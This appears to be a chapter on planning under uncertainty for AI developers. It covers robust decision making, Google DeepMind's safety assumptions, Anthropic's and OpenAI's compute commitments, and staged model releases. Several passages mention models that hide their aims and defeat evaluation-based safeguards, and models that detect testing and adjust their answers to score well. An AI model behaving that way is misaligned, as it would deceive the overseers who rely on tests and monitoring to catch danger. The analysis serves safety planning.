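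2. **Test every strategy in many futures.** The computer searched for combinations of inputs that were as varied as possible but still reproduced the economic record from 1950 to 2000. It found 1,611. All of them fitted the past, yet their emissions for the middle of this century differed by up to a factor of ten.
3. **Find out where each strategy fails.** Software looks for conditions that the failures have in common, such as high costs combined with slow adoption. These conditions become the scenarios, so each scenario describes a weakness in a particular plan.
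4. **Compare the trade-offs.** The analysts show how the strategies rank as a damaging scenario becomes more likely, and the people responsible decide how much they would give up to be protected against it.
5. **Improve the strategies and repeat.** Often this means making a strategy adaptive, by adding a sign to watch for and a planned response.

Combining the tax with the subsidy had the smallest maximum regret and also kept regret low across the widest range of futures.

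The AI developer could improve strategy B in the same way, by starting with B and switching to C if tests indicate that the future is hard. Suppose switching late gives a payoff of 45 in the hard future, slightly less than C's 50. Suppose also that the tests detect a hard future 60% of the time, and raise a false alarm 10% of the time in the other two. The payoffs become:

- easy: 0.9 × 80 + 0.1 × 50 = 77
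- intermediate: 0.9 × 60 + 0.1 × 45 = 58.5
- hard: 0.6 × 45 + 0.4 × 30 = 39

If the futures are equally likely, the expected value rises from 56.7 to 58.2. The worst payoff rises from 30 to 39, but the largest regret rises from 20 to 23 because false alarms reduce the payoff when safety is easy.

If the worst case looked just like the best, as Anthropic feared, the tests would raise the alarm equally often in every future, say 10% of the time. The payoff in the hard future would be 31.5 and the expected value would fall to 55.7, which is worse than never switching. Research that makes the tests better at distinguishing the futures therefore has to come before a strategy that depends on them. Anthropic's bet on interpretability follows this logic.

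Robust decision making still requires judgement. One common measure of robustness is the number of futures in which a strategy's regret stays within a set limit. If the limit is 20, the original strategy B passes in all three futures, while A and C each pass in two. If the limit is 15, C passes in two and B in one. A planner who sets the limit after seeing the results can therefore call either B or C the robust choice.

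The method is also harder to apply to AI safety than to its usual problems. RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration* (2025) lists water planning, energy and coastal protection. Engineers know a good deal about how a reservoir behaves in a drought, and Robalino and Lempert could check their futures against 50 years of data. Nobody has records of how AI systems far more capable than people behave. A computer could generate thousands of futures from an untested model of AI safety, but if the model left out the main danger, so would every future. A developer may learn more by arguing about each number in a small table.

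### Assumption-based planning

RAND also developed a simpler method, which needs no computer model because it starts from an existing plan. Dewar, Builder and colleagues designed it for the US Army, whose planners had been extending trends up to 30 years ahead (*Assumption-Based Planning*, 1993).

The planner begins by listing what the plan takes for granted, including things nobody has written down. An assumption is *load-bearing* if the plan would have to change significantly should the assumption prove false. It is *vulnerable* if something that could plausibly happen within the planning period would make it false. The planner concentrates on assumptions that are both, and prepares three things for each:

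- a *signpost*, which is an event or threshold that shows the assumption is failing
- a *shaping action*, which makes the assumption more likely to hold
- a *hedging action*, which prepares the organisation in case it fails anyway

In his later book, also called *Assumption-Based Planning*, Dewar uses the example of a romantic dinner on a restaurant's patio. The plan assumes good weather, so a forecast of rain is a signpost. It also assumes the car will work. Taking an unreliable car to a garage beforehand is a shaping action, while arranging to borrow a neighbour's is a hedging action. The most dangerous assumption may be one the planner never thought about, for example that the guest likes seafood.

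Companies also miss assumptions like this. In 2000 Dewar's team pointed out to a manufacturer that its plans relied on the economic boom continuing. The head of planning was surprised but agreed to consider a downturn, and one began before the company had finished that work.

This example shows that the method can find a hidden assumption, but not that it leads to better results. Dewar and colleagues admitted that nothing done in the short term can prove a planning method works, and that following one plan over time can't either without a competing plan for comparison. They judged the method by whether planners found it useful, which is a weak test because planners can like a method that doesn't improve their decisions.

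### Google DeepMind's five assumptions

AI developers rarely publish the assumptions behind their safety plans in enough detail for an outsider to use this method. Google DeepMind is an exception. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) lists five assumptions and gives the evidence for each. The plan concerns AI that matches the top 1% of skilled adults across a wide range of non-physical tasks.

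The table shows what each assumption supports. Shah and colleagues themselves explain what would happen if the current approach to AI stalled or gave way to another. The other consequences follow from each assumption's role in their plan.

| Assumption | What it supports | What follows if it is false |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI will continue to come from more compute and data, learning and search, and better algorithms | Safety research on today's kind of model | If progress stalls, much of the research matters less, but so does the danger. If a different approach takes over, the company has to rethink the plan |
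| AI will not stop improving at human level | Using AI to help people supervise AI | People can supervise AI without much help, so some of the work is unnecessary |
| Nobody knows when highly capable AI will arrive, but 2030 is plausible | Safeguards that developers can add quickly to current training methods | If it is clearly decades away, slower research with stronger guarantees is a better investment |
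| AI may greatly speed up its own development | Using AI to speed up safety research too | Human researchers have more time to react |
| General ability will not jump suddenly without a large increase in compute or research effort | Testing step by step, and preparing only for abilities that are foreseeable | Dangerous abilities may arrive before the safeguards |

In Dewar's terms, the assumptions about human-level AI and faster research are the safest ones to get wrong. If either is false, Google DeepMind will have prepared for a danger that is smaller or slower than it expected. The evidence that AI can surpass people is also strong, at least for narrow tasks. In 2024 the best chess program had a rating of 3,643, while the human record was 2,882. At those ratings, the program would be expected to score about 99% against the record holder.

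The evidence that AI will greatly speed up its own development is less clear. Shah and colleagues use a simple model in which AI does all the research on a fixed stock of compute:

growth rate of A = θ × c^λ × A^(λ − β)

A is the efficiency of AI software, c is the amount of compute and θ is a constant. The exponent λ measures how much extra research effort helps, and β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. Each improvement makes the next one come faster if λ is larger than β, but progress slows down if λ is smaller.

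The best data come from computer chess, where researchers estimated the ratio λ/β at 0.83 with a standard error of 0.15. The 95% range is about 0.54 to 1.12, which includes both outcomes. The model also omits the compute needed for experiments, which makes its estimate of speed too high, and growth in compute, which makes it too low. Shah and colleagues concluded only that runaway acceleration is plausible. METR later found that Anthropic's models were improving almost twice as fast as before, which makes some acceleration more likely but doesn't show that it will reinforce itself.

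The plan depends on the assumption that today's approach to AI will continue, which looked fairly secure up to 2030. The compute used in the largest training runs had been growing about fourfold a year. Shah and colleagues cite a study that found enough power, chips and data for a run in 2030 with 10,000 times the compute of GPT-4. At fourfold a year, that increase takes about six and a half years. Shah and colleagues found no rival approach that came close to matching the current one, though they acknowledged that they could have missed one. A system that matched frontier models without relying mainly on learning from data would be a sign that the assumption was failing.

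The assumption of no sudden jumps deserves the most attention, because if it fails, Google DeepMind will be underprepared. The assumption concerns how much AI improves for a given increase in compute and research, not how much it improves in a given time. If AI did ten years' worth of research in a month, its abilities could leap within that month without violating the assumption. Safety staff would have only that month to react, so the plan also relies on AI to speed up their work.

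According to Shah and colleagues, Google DeepMind can tolerate jumps in AI capability if they are not too large or too frequent and each is confined to a narrow skill. They found that combined scores on many tests usually rise smoothly with compute. Scores on single tasks are less predictable, but very few went from chance level to above 90% in one step. One that did was GPT-3's score on a set of mathematical word problems.

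In both examples, the newer model had used about ten times as much training compute as the one before. That suggests testing models at smaller increases in compute as a shaping action. The plan's monitoring and access controls are already a hedging action, because they are meant to prevent severe harm even if a model turns out to be misaligned. But these precautions might not help if someone outside the company found a way to get much more capability out of a model already on sale. Many users could then gain abilities that nobody had tested for safety.

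The paper also shows how quickly a supporting assumption can become outdated. Google DeepMind put off work on *goal drift*, in which a model's aims change as it learns during use, partly because AI was poor at picking up new skills on the spot. Shah and colleagues pointed to ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles designed to be easy for people and hard for AI, and advised monitoring AI's ability to pick up new skills. By July 2026, Claude Opus 5 had scored 97.5% on the original version, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *Claude Opus 5*. That score removes one reason for putting off the work, though it doesn't show that a model's goals will drift. It is a signpost in Dewar's terms, and Google DeepMind should now reconsider the delay.

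### When a portfolio is a mistake or an excuse

Both companies spread their safety work over several methods, which can be a mistake if each method needs a large effort to produce anything. Suppose a developer has 90 researchers and three possible research programmes. Only one can succeed, and each is equally likely to be that one. If a programme needs at least 45 people, assigning 30 to each guarantees failure, while assigning 45 to each of two programmes gives a two-thirds chance of success.

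The answer changes if small teams can make useful progress. If a programme's results grow with the square root of its staff, giving each of the three programmes 30 people produces √30, or 5.5 units of progress, on whichever one works. Putting all 90 people on a single programme produces √90, or 9.5 units, but only a third of the time, for an average of 3.2. A developer should therefore find out how large a team each method needs before dividing its staff.

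A portfolio also gives less protection if its parts fail together. Investors hold shares in many companies because one can have a bad year while others do well. But several safety techniques depend on people or AI judging how a model behaves, and a model that could hide its aims might defeat all of them at once. Adding another such technique would help very little. Interpretability and access controls are better additions, because interpretability examines what happens inside the model and access controls can limit the damage even if nobody detects the deception.

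The more serious complaint is that a company can use a portfolio to justify what it already wanted to do. Anthropic's essay gave reasons to work with large models in every scenario, such as developing better methods if safety is moderately hard and proving that safety is impossible if that is the case. Anthropic accepted that nobody should build very advanced AI in the pessimistic case, and acknowledged that its own research could speed up the spread of dangerous technology. But its main activity was the same in all three scenarios until the evidence became convincing, which Anthropic said might not happen until very powerful systems existed. Google DeepMind's assumptions similarly favour safeguards that fit its existing way of training models, and its paper excludes longer-term foundational research from its scope.

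A good strategy may well suit several futures, so none of this proves that either plan is an excuse. Outsiders could judge a plan better if the company said in advance how it would divide its staff and what would make it change that division. For example, it could promise to move a fifth of its safety researchers from improving techniques to measuring danger if two separate teams found a model hiding its aims. Anthropic said in 2023 that it expected to reallocate resources quickly as it learned which scenario it was in, but its essay didn't specify the shares or the conditions for changing them.

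## Buying computing capacity before demand is known

Buying compute is the clearest example of an expensive decision that an AI company makes under uncertainty. The company orders a data centre a year or two before it knows the demand and can't easily hand it back, whereas it can move researchers to another project within weeks.

### Amodei's cone of uncertainty

Anthropic's annualised revenue grew about tenfold a year for three years. It reached roughly $100 million at the end of 2023, $1 billion a year later and $9–10 billion at the end of 2025. At the DealBook Summit in December 2025, Amodei said he didn't know whether annualised revenue would be $20 billion or $50 billion in another year. He calls this the "cone of uncertainty" because the range of possible revenue widens the further ahead he looks.

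A company that buys too little compute loses customers to its rivals, but if it buys too much, it may not earn enough to pay for it. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026), Amodei said that Anthropic plans around a low-growth case near the 10th percentile so that it can still pay its bills if demand is weaker than expected.

Amodei gave figures for the danger of buying too much in a February 2026 interview with Patel, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. Suppose Anthropic starts 2026 with $10 billion in annualised revenue and buys enough compute for revenue to grow tenfold in each of the next two years. It would order compute costing $1 trillion a year from the end of 2027, or $5 trillion over five years. The table shows the first-year outcome if growth is slower, or if the same growth comes a year late.

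| Growth | Revenue at end of 2026 | Revenue at end of 2027 | Shortfall against a $1 trillion bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10x a year | $100 billion | $1 trillion | None |
| 5x a year | $50 billion | $250 billion | $750 billion |
| 10x a year, starting a year late | $10 billion | $100 billion | $900 billion |

Either disappointment would bankrupt the company. Amodei said that even revenue of $800 billion would, and that no hedge could prevent it.

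Patel thought this caution was hard to square with Amodei's hunch that AI equal to "a country of geniuses in a data center" would exist within one or two years. He reasoned that such a system would be worth trillions of dollars, so someone who really expected it should buy as much compute as possible, especially if a rival might. Amodei answered that he was fairly sure of the technology but much less sure how soon customers would pay for it. Revenue could follow in a year or two, or conceivably in five. A company that spent $1 trillion a year would gain some advantage over one that spent $300 billion, but it might go bankrupt before it benefited.

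Amodei's argument is stronger, because a developer can believe its own forecast and still buy cautiously. A developer that is 80% confident of its growth forecast, and stakes the whole company on it three years in a row, has a 51% chance (0.8³) of surviving. However, his example is extreme, since it assumes that Anthropic spends all of its expected revenue on compute. He said that in practice a company buys enough to support hundreds of billions in revenue, not trillions, and accepts some risk of buying too much or too little.

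### How much to order

Newspaper sellers have the same problem on a smaller scale. They buy the day's papers before they know how many they will sell, and the leftovers are worthless by evening. The standard solution, often called the newsvendor rule, compares the cost of having one unit too few (c_u) with the cost of having one too many (c_o). The seller should keep adding to the order until

probability that demand is no more than the order = c_u / (c_u + c_o)

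Beyond that point, the next unit is too likely to go unsold to be worth its cost.

Suppose a developer expects demand of between $20 billion and $50 billion next year, with every value equally likely. The range is Amodei's, but the costs below are invented. Serving each dollar of demand takes 70 cents of compute, which is wasted if the demand doesn't appear. The developer also loses 70 cents on each dollar of demand it can't meet, 30 cents in profit and 40 cents because some disappointed customers never return.

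The ratio is 0.7 / (0.7 + 0.7) = 0.5, so the developer should order enough compute for the midpoint of the range, $35 billion. That compute costs 0.7 × $35 billion = $24.5 billion. If demand turns out to be only $20 billion, the developer loses $4.5 billion.

If the developer has only $3 billion in reserve, it can survive the worst case only if 0.7 × order − 20 is no more than 3, which caps the order at $32.9 billion. Averaged over all levels of demand, the cap raises the cost of ordering the wrong amount only from $5.25 billion to about $5.36 billion. If the developer ignored the cap and ordered for $35 billion, it would run out of money whenever demand was below $21.5 billion, which has a 5% chance of happening. The newsvendor rule doesn't account for this risk because it averages bankruptcy in with other losses. That suits a newspaper seller who can order again the next day, but not a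 developer that could be bankrupted by a single order.

Amodei's 10th-percentile case also makes more sense as a test of survival than as an amount to order. In this example, the 10th percentile of demand is $23 billion. By the newsvendor rule, a developer should order capacity for only that much demand if each dollar of unmet demand costs it less than 8 cents, but the lost profit alone is 30 cents. A developer with $3 billion in reserve can order enough capacity to serve up to $37.1 billion of demand and still survive if demand is only $23 billion, so it can choose $35 billion. It accepts the risk that demand will be below $23 billion.

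### What flexibility is worth

The developer might also negotiate an exit clause that refunds half the cost of any capacity it doesn't use. A dollar of excess capacity would then cost 35 cents instead of 70, the ratio would rise to 0.7 / (0.7 + 0.35), or two-thirds, and the best order would be $40 billion. If demand were only $20 billion, the developer would pay $14 billion for the compute it uses and $7 billion for the rest, and lose $1 billion.

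The clause lets the developer buy more capacity with less risk. It reduces the average cost of ordering the wrong amount from $5.25 billion to $3.5 billion, so the developer should be willing to pay up to $1.75 billion for it. This amount is the clause's option value, the value of being able to decide later, when more is known. The clause is worth slightly more, about $1.86 billion, to the developer with only $3 billion in reserve, because it also removes the need for the cap.

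Being able to buy extra capacity at short notice is also valuable, but it makes the best first order smaller, not larger. Suppose last-minute compute costs a full dollar for each dollar of demand it serves. The developer makes no profit on those sales but keeps the customers, so each dollar of underestimated demand costs it 30 cents instead of 70. The best first order falls to $29 billion, the average cost of error to $3.15 billion and the worst loss to $0.3 billion. This option depends on someone else having spare capacity to sell, which is least likely when every developer has underestimated demand.

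AI developers also have an advantage over newspaper sellers because they can use spare processors for research. Amodei described a company that spends $100 billion a year on compute. It uses half to serve customers, who pay $150 billion, and half to train its next model, so it makes a profit of $50 billion. If customers want only $90 billion worth of service, the company needs $30 billion of compute to serve them. It can then use the other $70 billion for research, but it loses $10 billion. On this view, a developer makes a profit when it has underestimated demand and a loss when it has overestimated it.

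But using spare capacity for research doesn't bring in cash to pay suppliers. If the developer in the example values spare capacity at half its cost, it might order for $40 billion, as it would with the exit clause. Its worst cash loss would be $8 billion without a refund, compared with $1 billion with the exit clause.

### What demand turned out to be

Anthropic's revenue passed the top of Amodei's range. Its annualised revenue was about $81 billion at the end of October 2026, up $10 billion in a month, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Nvidia, Microsoft i Google stawiają na Anthropica. Nadchodzi gigantyczny debiut na giełdzie*. National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1* (2026) explains that Anthropic multiplies the last 28 days of usage fees by 13 and monthly subscription fees by 12, so a good month can inflate the annualised figure. Revenue actually earned is a stricter test, but it leads to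 a similar conclusion. It was $33.24 billion for the first nine months, according to The Tech Portal, and a fourth quarter at October's rate would bring the year to about $53 billion.

Anthropic's revenue even kept up with the tenfold annual growth that Amodei had said he couldn't buy compute for. At that pace, $10 billion in January becomes about $68 billion by the end of October. But growth has since slowed. Revenue rose 47% from the second quarter to the third, which is equivalent to 4.7x a year, and October's increase is equivalent to 4.9x. If that continues, a company that had bought compute for tenfold growth throughout 2027 would be in the trouble Amodei described. Demand for compute also depends partly on how good the next model is. Mowshowitz attributes the slower third quarter largely to customers preferring OpenAI's models to Anthropic's.

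Anthropic's results also fit Amodei's theory of profit. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026), the company said that demand had consistently exceeded its available compute. It earned $2.08 for each dollar it spent on compute in the second quarter of 2026, up from 40 cents at the start of 2025, and linked the change to buying capacity 12 to 18 months ahead. It made an operating profit of $974 million that quarter and an operating loss of $567 million in the next. Rijo's *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (2026) attributes the loss to buying $5 billion of capacity at short notice.

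In hindsight Anthropic ordered too little, though the shortage was partly its own choice. Tom's Hardware calculates that serving customers took at most 27% of Anthropic's compute in the first half of the year, and most of the rest went to training, research and internal use. Anthropic could have served more customers by doing less research, at the risk of having a worse model to sell them later. One good year also doesn't prove that a larger order would have been wise, because nobody could have known in December 2025 that revenue would exceed the whole range.

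### What Anthropic owes

Anthropic has since bought far more. Its amended prospectus, filed on 10 November 2026, put its purchase and lease obligations at $900.9 billion, up from $895.4 billion eight days earlier. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) reports that nearly all of it is for compute and infrastructure. Of the total, $70.7 billion falls due in the year to September 2027. EconoTimes reports that $451.6 billion is due before the end of 2030, with almost all the rest spread over 2031 to 2045. Subtracting the $70.7 billion leaves $380.9 billion for the 39 months from October 2027 to December 2030, or about $117 billion a year.

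Anthropic's share sale gave it a much larger cash reserve. On 18 November it priced the shares at $83, above its announced range of $70 to $78, and Hindustan Times reports that it raised about $79.4 billion. Six technology companies, including Nvidia, Broadcom and Microsoft, bought another $26 billion of stock privately. Together with the $131.8 billion Anthropic held at the end of September, this makes about $237 billion. *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (Stan, 2026) reports that the shares closed their first day at just over $97. On 27 November Anthropic's finance chief, Rao, reported selling 830,000 shares at about $90 to $92 (*SEC Form 4*, 2026).

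A rough calculation shows how long this reserve would last if revenue were weak. Suppose revenue stops growing at $81 billion a year. Partner fees and marketing took about 19% of revenue in the first half of 2026, and at that rate about $66 billion a year would be left for compute. Anthropic would draw about $5 billion from its reserve in the first year and about $52 billion a year after that, and would still have about $64 billion at the end of 2030, before salaries and other costs. If revenue instead halved immediately and stayed at that level, the money would run out early in 2030. Amodei told Patel that things would have to go "pretty badly" for Anthropic to be in financial trouble. These figures support his claim, as long as the company doesn't keep adding commitments at the rate it did this year.

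### How much it can cancel

Most of the large contracts have no useful exit clause. Anthropic must pay Google $121.3 billion, Amazon $110 billion and Microsoft $44.9 billion whether or not it uses the capacity (Sean, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*). If it spends less than the Amazon minimum, it has to pay the difference, and it can cancel only if Amazon seriously breaches the contract, according to Mint's *Why Anthropic could owe Amazon $110 b*. Anthropic has some protection against delays because it pays the three companies only as they deliver.

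One of Anthropic's agreements with SpaceX is much more flexible. According to SpaceX's prospectus, as cited in Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, but either side can cancel on 90 days' notice. If Anthropic cancelled with about 30 months left, it would owe about $3.75 billion instead of roughly $37.5 billion. But SpaceX can cancel too, perhaps when compute is scarce and another customer offers more, so Anthropic can't count on the capacity. UA.News' *Anthropic commits up to $567 billion for computing capacity* (2026), which relays a Fortune report, puts all of Anthropic's 2026 agreements with SpaceX at up to $120.5 billion, and the others may have different terms.

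Anthropic can avoid perhaps a fifth of the cost across all its suppliers. Reuters reported in September that about 80% of the spending in an earlier draft of the prospectus was non-cancellable or payable regardless of use, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026). If the developer in the example could drop a fifth of its $35 billion order at no charge, its worst result would improve from a loss of $4.5 billion to a profit of $0.4 billion. It is unclear whether Anthropic could drop its remaining fifth on such good terms.

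Anthropic can also move work between four kinds of chip, from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD. This doesn't reduce what it owes, but it makes a late delivery from one supplier less likely to stop a project. The company has also begun taking on longer obligations by leasing computing equipment that partners will house and power, so that it depends less on cloud companies that compete with it. UA.News puts the payments under the five-year lease at $125.2 billion.

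Suppliers carry part of the risk. Cape Fear Advisors describes a separate company that bought Google's chips and leases them to Anthropic. The company has about $35 billion of debt, of which Broadcom guarantees $29 billion. Amazon has agreed to lend Anthropic up to $15 billion as it reaches certain levels of capacity. These arrangements let Anthropic grow faster than it could with its own money, but they would be least dependable in a general AI slump, when its suppliers would be losing money too.

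### Customers can leave

Anthropic's customers can cut their spending much more easily than Anthropic can. Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that about 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay for what they use. Many of them can reduce their use or leave with little or no notice. Anthropic has started offering lower prices to customers who commit to a minimum over several years. In June it had about $10.8 billion of revenue under contract but not yet earned, which is 1.2% of its $900.9 billion in obligations.

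In his interview with Patel, Amodei described business revenue as less fickle than consumer revenue. Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing* (2026) reports that Anthropic's net revenue retention was about 900% in September, meaning that existing customers were spending about nine times as much as a year before. But that figure comes from a boom, so it gives little evidence of what customers would do in a downturn. newmoney's *Οι 240.000 λέξεις της Anthropic που τρομάζουν τους επενδυτές* reports that revenue is also concentrated, with five customers providing 25% of it in the first nine months of the year. At October's revenue rate, losing all five would cost Anthropic about $20 billion a year.

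In September Amodei called for the industry to improve its models more slowly. A developer that does so may have less to sell while still having to pay for the compute it ordered. Exit clauses and cash reserves make it easier to slow down, a safety benefit that the newsvendor rule leaves out.

### Why the published totals differ

Press reports in the autumn of 2026 gave very different figures for Anthropic's commitments. Most of the differences come from what each one counts.

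| Total | What it counts | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|
| $320 billion | Obligations in the prospectus's standard table, mostly purchases | National Law Review |
| At least $475 billion | Future purchases from cloud companies | Kahn |
| At least $518 billion | Infrastructure spending over a decade, from an earlier confidential draft | Reuters, cited by IBTimes UK |
| $542–567 billion | $417 billion in supplier agreements, plus $125–150 billion reserved for 2028 to 2031 | Fortune, cited by UA.News |
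| About $637 billion | Contracts with seven named suppliers | Kahawatungu |
| Up to $750 billion | Cloud purchases and chip leases | Kahn |
| About $800 billion | The outlet's own sum of contracts for chip capacity | Tom's Hardware |
| Up to $807 billion | Fixed commitments and possible further spending | MarketWatch, cited by IBTimes UK |
| $900.9 billion | Purchases and leases through 2045, by Anthropic's own count | EconoTimes |

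Even the last figure leaves out another $150–175 billion that Anthropic expects to pay under arrangements with no fixed dollar amount, according to National Law Review. Including these payments brings the total to between $1.05 trillion and $1.08 trillion.

The most useful figures for judging whether Anthropic can pay its bills are the $70.7 billion due by September 2027 and the $451.6 billion due by the end of 2030. None of the totals above shows whether it can, because a dollar due in 2044 is a much smaller problem than a dollar due next year.

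### OpenAI's larger bet

OpenAI started with bigger plans and has changed them several times. In January 2025 it and its partners announced Stargate, a project to invest $500 billion in American data centres over four years. By November 2025 Altman described commitments of about $1.4 trillion over eight years, when OpenAI expected to end the year with just over $20 billion in annualised revenue. CNBC reported that in February 2026 the company told investors it planned to spend about $600 billion on compute by 2030.

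OpenAI's planned spending fell by about a third per year. Spread evenly, $1.4 trillion over eight years is $175 billion a year, and $600 billion over the five years from 2026 to 2030 is $120 billion a year. The total fell by more than half because the new plan also covers fewer years. The February plan tied spending more closely to expected revenue, after investors had questioned how OpenAI would pay for the larger plan.

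Altman gave his reasons in November 2025. Data centres take a long time to build, OpenAI already had to limit how much customers could use its products, and he thought having too little compute was more likely and more harmful than having too much. He also accepted that OpenAI should be allowed to fail if it got this wrong.

Under the newsvendor rule, Altman puts a higher cost on unmet demand. If each dollar of unmet demand costs $1.40 instead of 70 cents, the ratio rises to two-thirds and the best order rises to $40 billion. The order is the same with the exit clause, but without it the worst loss is $8 billion, so two companies can buy the same amount of compute and run very different risks.

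In February Amodei said he had the impression that some of his competitors hadn't "written down the spreadsheet" and didn't understand the risks they were taking. Anthropic's obligations through 2030 now average about $106 billion a year, not far below the $120 billion in OpenAI's February plan. The two companies differ more in revenue. Anthropic's yearly obligations are about 1.3 times its annualised revenue in October, while OpenAI's planned spending is about 2.4 times the $50 billion it had reached by the end of November. The comparison is rough because Anthropic's figure is a legal obligation and OpenAI's is a plan from ten months ago.

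OpenAI told investors in February that it expected more than $280 billion in revenue in 2030. Reaching that from $50 billion now would take growth of about 60% a year, which is much slower than its recent growth but would have to last much longer. It has already missed its outlook for this quarter. Anthropic has raised money by selling shares to the public, but Altman has said OpenAI won't do so this year. OpenAI could cut its plans in February because some of the $1.4 trillion was not yet under contract. Once it signs a contract like Anthropic's with Amazon, it will have to pay even if demand is lower than expected.

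## Learning from releases and changing course

A developer that has committed to years of computing capacity can still decide a few months at a time what to train and release. If it takes a limited step, watches what happens and then chooses the next one, it doesn't need to know where all the steps will lead.

The political scientist Charles Lindblom described government officials working this way in *The Science of "Muddling Through"* (1959). They usually consider a few options that differ slightly from what they already do, rather than comparing every possible policy against a full list of goals. They try one and correct it later. Lindblom thought this was more sensible than it looked, because officials can predict the effects of a small change from similar changes in the past, and can correct a small mistake fairly quickly.

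Expanding the use of a new AI model in small steps limits the damage it can do. Suppose customers use the model 10,000 times without a serious failure. If failures are independent, the developer can be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below about 3 in 10,000, because at that rate the chance of seeing none would be only 0.9997^10,000, or about 5%. If the developer then allows 100,000 uses, it should expect at most about 30 failures. If it went straight to 100 million uses on the same evidence, it could face 30,000. By expanding tenfold at a time, and stopping to fix whatever goes wrong, the developer can keep each stage to about 30 failures.

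This only works if each stage resembles the one before. Organisations can learn little from the early results about a more capable model, or about attackers who were not among the first customers. And 30 failures are far too many if a single one could be catastrophic.

### The staged release of GPT-2

OpenAI first released a model in stages in 2019. The model, GPT-2, learned to write by predicting the next word in 40 gigabytes of text from the internet. According to OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019), the company released a much smaller version in February and withheld the full model because it was concerned about malicious uses, such as mass-producing misleading news articles and spam.

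OpenAI had no plan for further stages when it released the first version of GPT-2, which had 124 million parameters (the numbers that a model adjusts as it learns), or 8% of the full model's 1,558 million. MIT Technology Review reported that in May OpenAI moved from withholding the full model to releasing it in stages. The second version was about a quarter of full size, and the third, released in August, was about half. OpenAI said in August that it planned to release the full model within a few months, but that misuse of the half-size version or a discovery by its research partners could change its mind. It didn't specify how much misuse would change the plan.

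The company released the full model in November. By then its partners had shown that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda, but OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse. In a survey by researchers at Cornell University, people rated the credibility of the full model's writing at 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the half-size model and 6.07 for the quarter-size one. Releasing the full model therefore added little to a danger OpenAI had already had time to study. Waiting longer would also have achieved little, since two recent graduates had trained their own copy of GPT-2 in August with about $50,000 of computing.

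Altman says the worry about GPT-2, though misplaced, led OpenAI to iterative deployment, which he considers one of the company's most important discoveries. A minor precaution can be justified even if the fear behind it proves wrong, and a delay of about nine months was minor. But GPT-2 is weak evidence that staged releases prevent harm. The full model turned out to be fairly harmless, so OpenAI never had to stop at any stage.

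OpenAI has also extended the idea since 2019. The four versions of GPT-2 were different sizes of one model, but iterative deployment covers successive generations of models, and each may have abilities the last one lacked.

### The argument of "Planning for AGI and beyond"

OpenAI gave its fullest argument for iterative deployment in its 2023 essay *Planning for AGI and beyond*. It runs roughly as follows:

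1. What seems right in theory often turns out strangely in practice, and most expert predictions about AI have been wrong. A developer therefore can't work out the best decisions in advance.
2. By running less powerful systems in the real world, a developer finds out what it missed while the stakes are fairly low. Otherwise it might have only one chance to get a very powerful system right.
3. A gradual transition gives the public and governments time to see what AI does, adapt the economy and pass laws.
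4. Wide use of AI is mostly good in itself, and wide access leads to more research and spreads power among more people.
5. A developer should therefore release successively more powerful systems and learn quickly from each, while becoming more cautious as it gets closer to AGI.

OpenAI said it would significantly change its plans for continuous deployment if the harm from releases began to outweigh the benefit, for example because they helped malicious people or accelerated an unsafe race. It did not say how it would measure that balance.

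The record of AI forecasts supports the first premise. The second is less certain, because it assumes that developers can learn about stronger systems from how weaker ones fail. Customers can show a company that its chatbot gives bad medical advice, but they are much less likely to show it how a future model will behave once that model can recognise when someone is testing it.

Releases can also make the transition less gradual. After OpenAI launched ChatGPT in late 2022, Google and others rushed to release their own chatbots. People got to know the technology earlier than they would have if every company had kept its models private, but they had less time between model generations.

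OpenAI expected this problem to get worse. In the same essay, it predicted that AI able to speed up its own development could bring major changes surprisingly quickly, especially in the final stages. A developer that relies on learning from each release would then have the least time to learn when mistakes were most dangerous. OpenAI said developers would probably need to coordinate a slowdown at critical moments, so even in 2023 its case for iterative deployment depended partly on its rivals' cooperation. In April 2026, Altman added that iterative deployment was not meant to be the company's only safety strategy.

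### Anthropic's experiments and the first Claude

Anthropic made a similar argument for experiments in its 2023 essay. Its researchers thought science moves quickly only when people keep checking their ideas against what they are studying. There are so many possible AI systems, failures and remedies that researchers who relied on theory alone could spend years on problems that never arise and miss serious ones that do.

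The company summed up its attitude as "planning is indispensable, but plans are useless", a variation on a remark by President Eisenhower. Planning is useful because researchers who have written down what they expect can tell when a result is surprising. They should then be willing to drop the plan.

Unlike OpenAI, Anthropic based its argument mainly on laboratory experiments. It still wanted to work with the largest models, because some dangers might appear only in systems close to human ability and some safety techniques don't work on small models. One such technique is debate, in which AI systems argue against each other to help a person judge a question that would otherwise be too hard.

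A company can run such experiments without releasing anything, as Anthropic did when it held back the first Claude in 2022. It gave up revenue and what it could have learned from customers, and began releasing Claude only after the gap between it and the best publicly available models had narrowed.

Waiting kept Anthropic from pushing its rivals to go faster. But a company that follows this rule lets its competitors decide when it releases a model. When a less cautious developer releases a better model, the more cautious one has less reason to hold back, whether or not anyone has made the technology safer.

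### When trial and error works

A developer can safely learn by trial and error if it can see its mistakes, undo them and understand their causes before it takes the next step.

AI developers learn about some mistakes from user complaints, but they are finding others harder to spot. In Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026), Altman said of the latest systems that "we are just sailing in unknown waters". According to РБК-Україна's *OpenAI виявила сліпу зону безпеки ШІ*, a Ukrainian report from December, OpenAI says that a fixed set of safety tests covers only known risks, and that a capable model may detect that it is being tested and adjust its answers to score well. OpenAI therefore recommends combining such tests with monitoring of models in real use and with AI agents that search for bad behaviour. Each method can catch failures that the others miss, though none can show that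 no failures remain.

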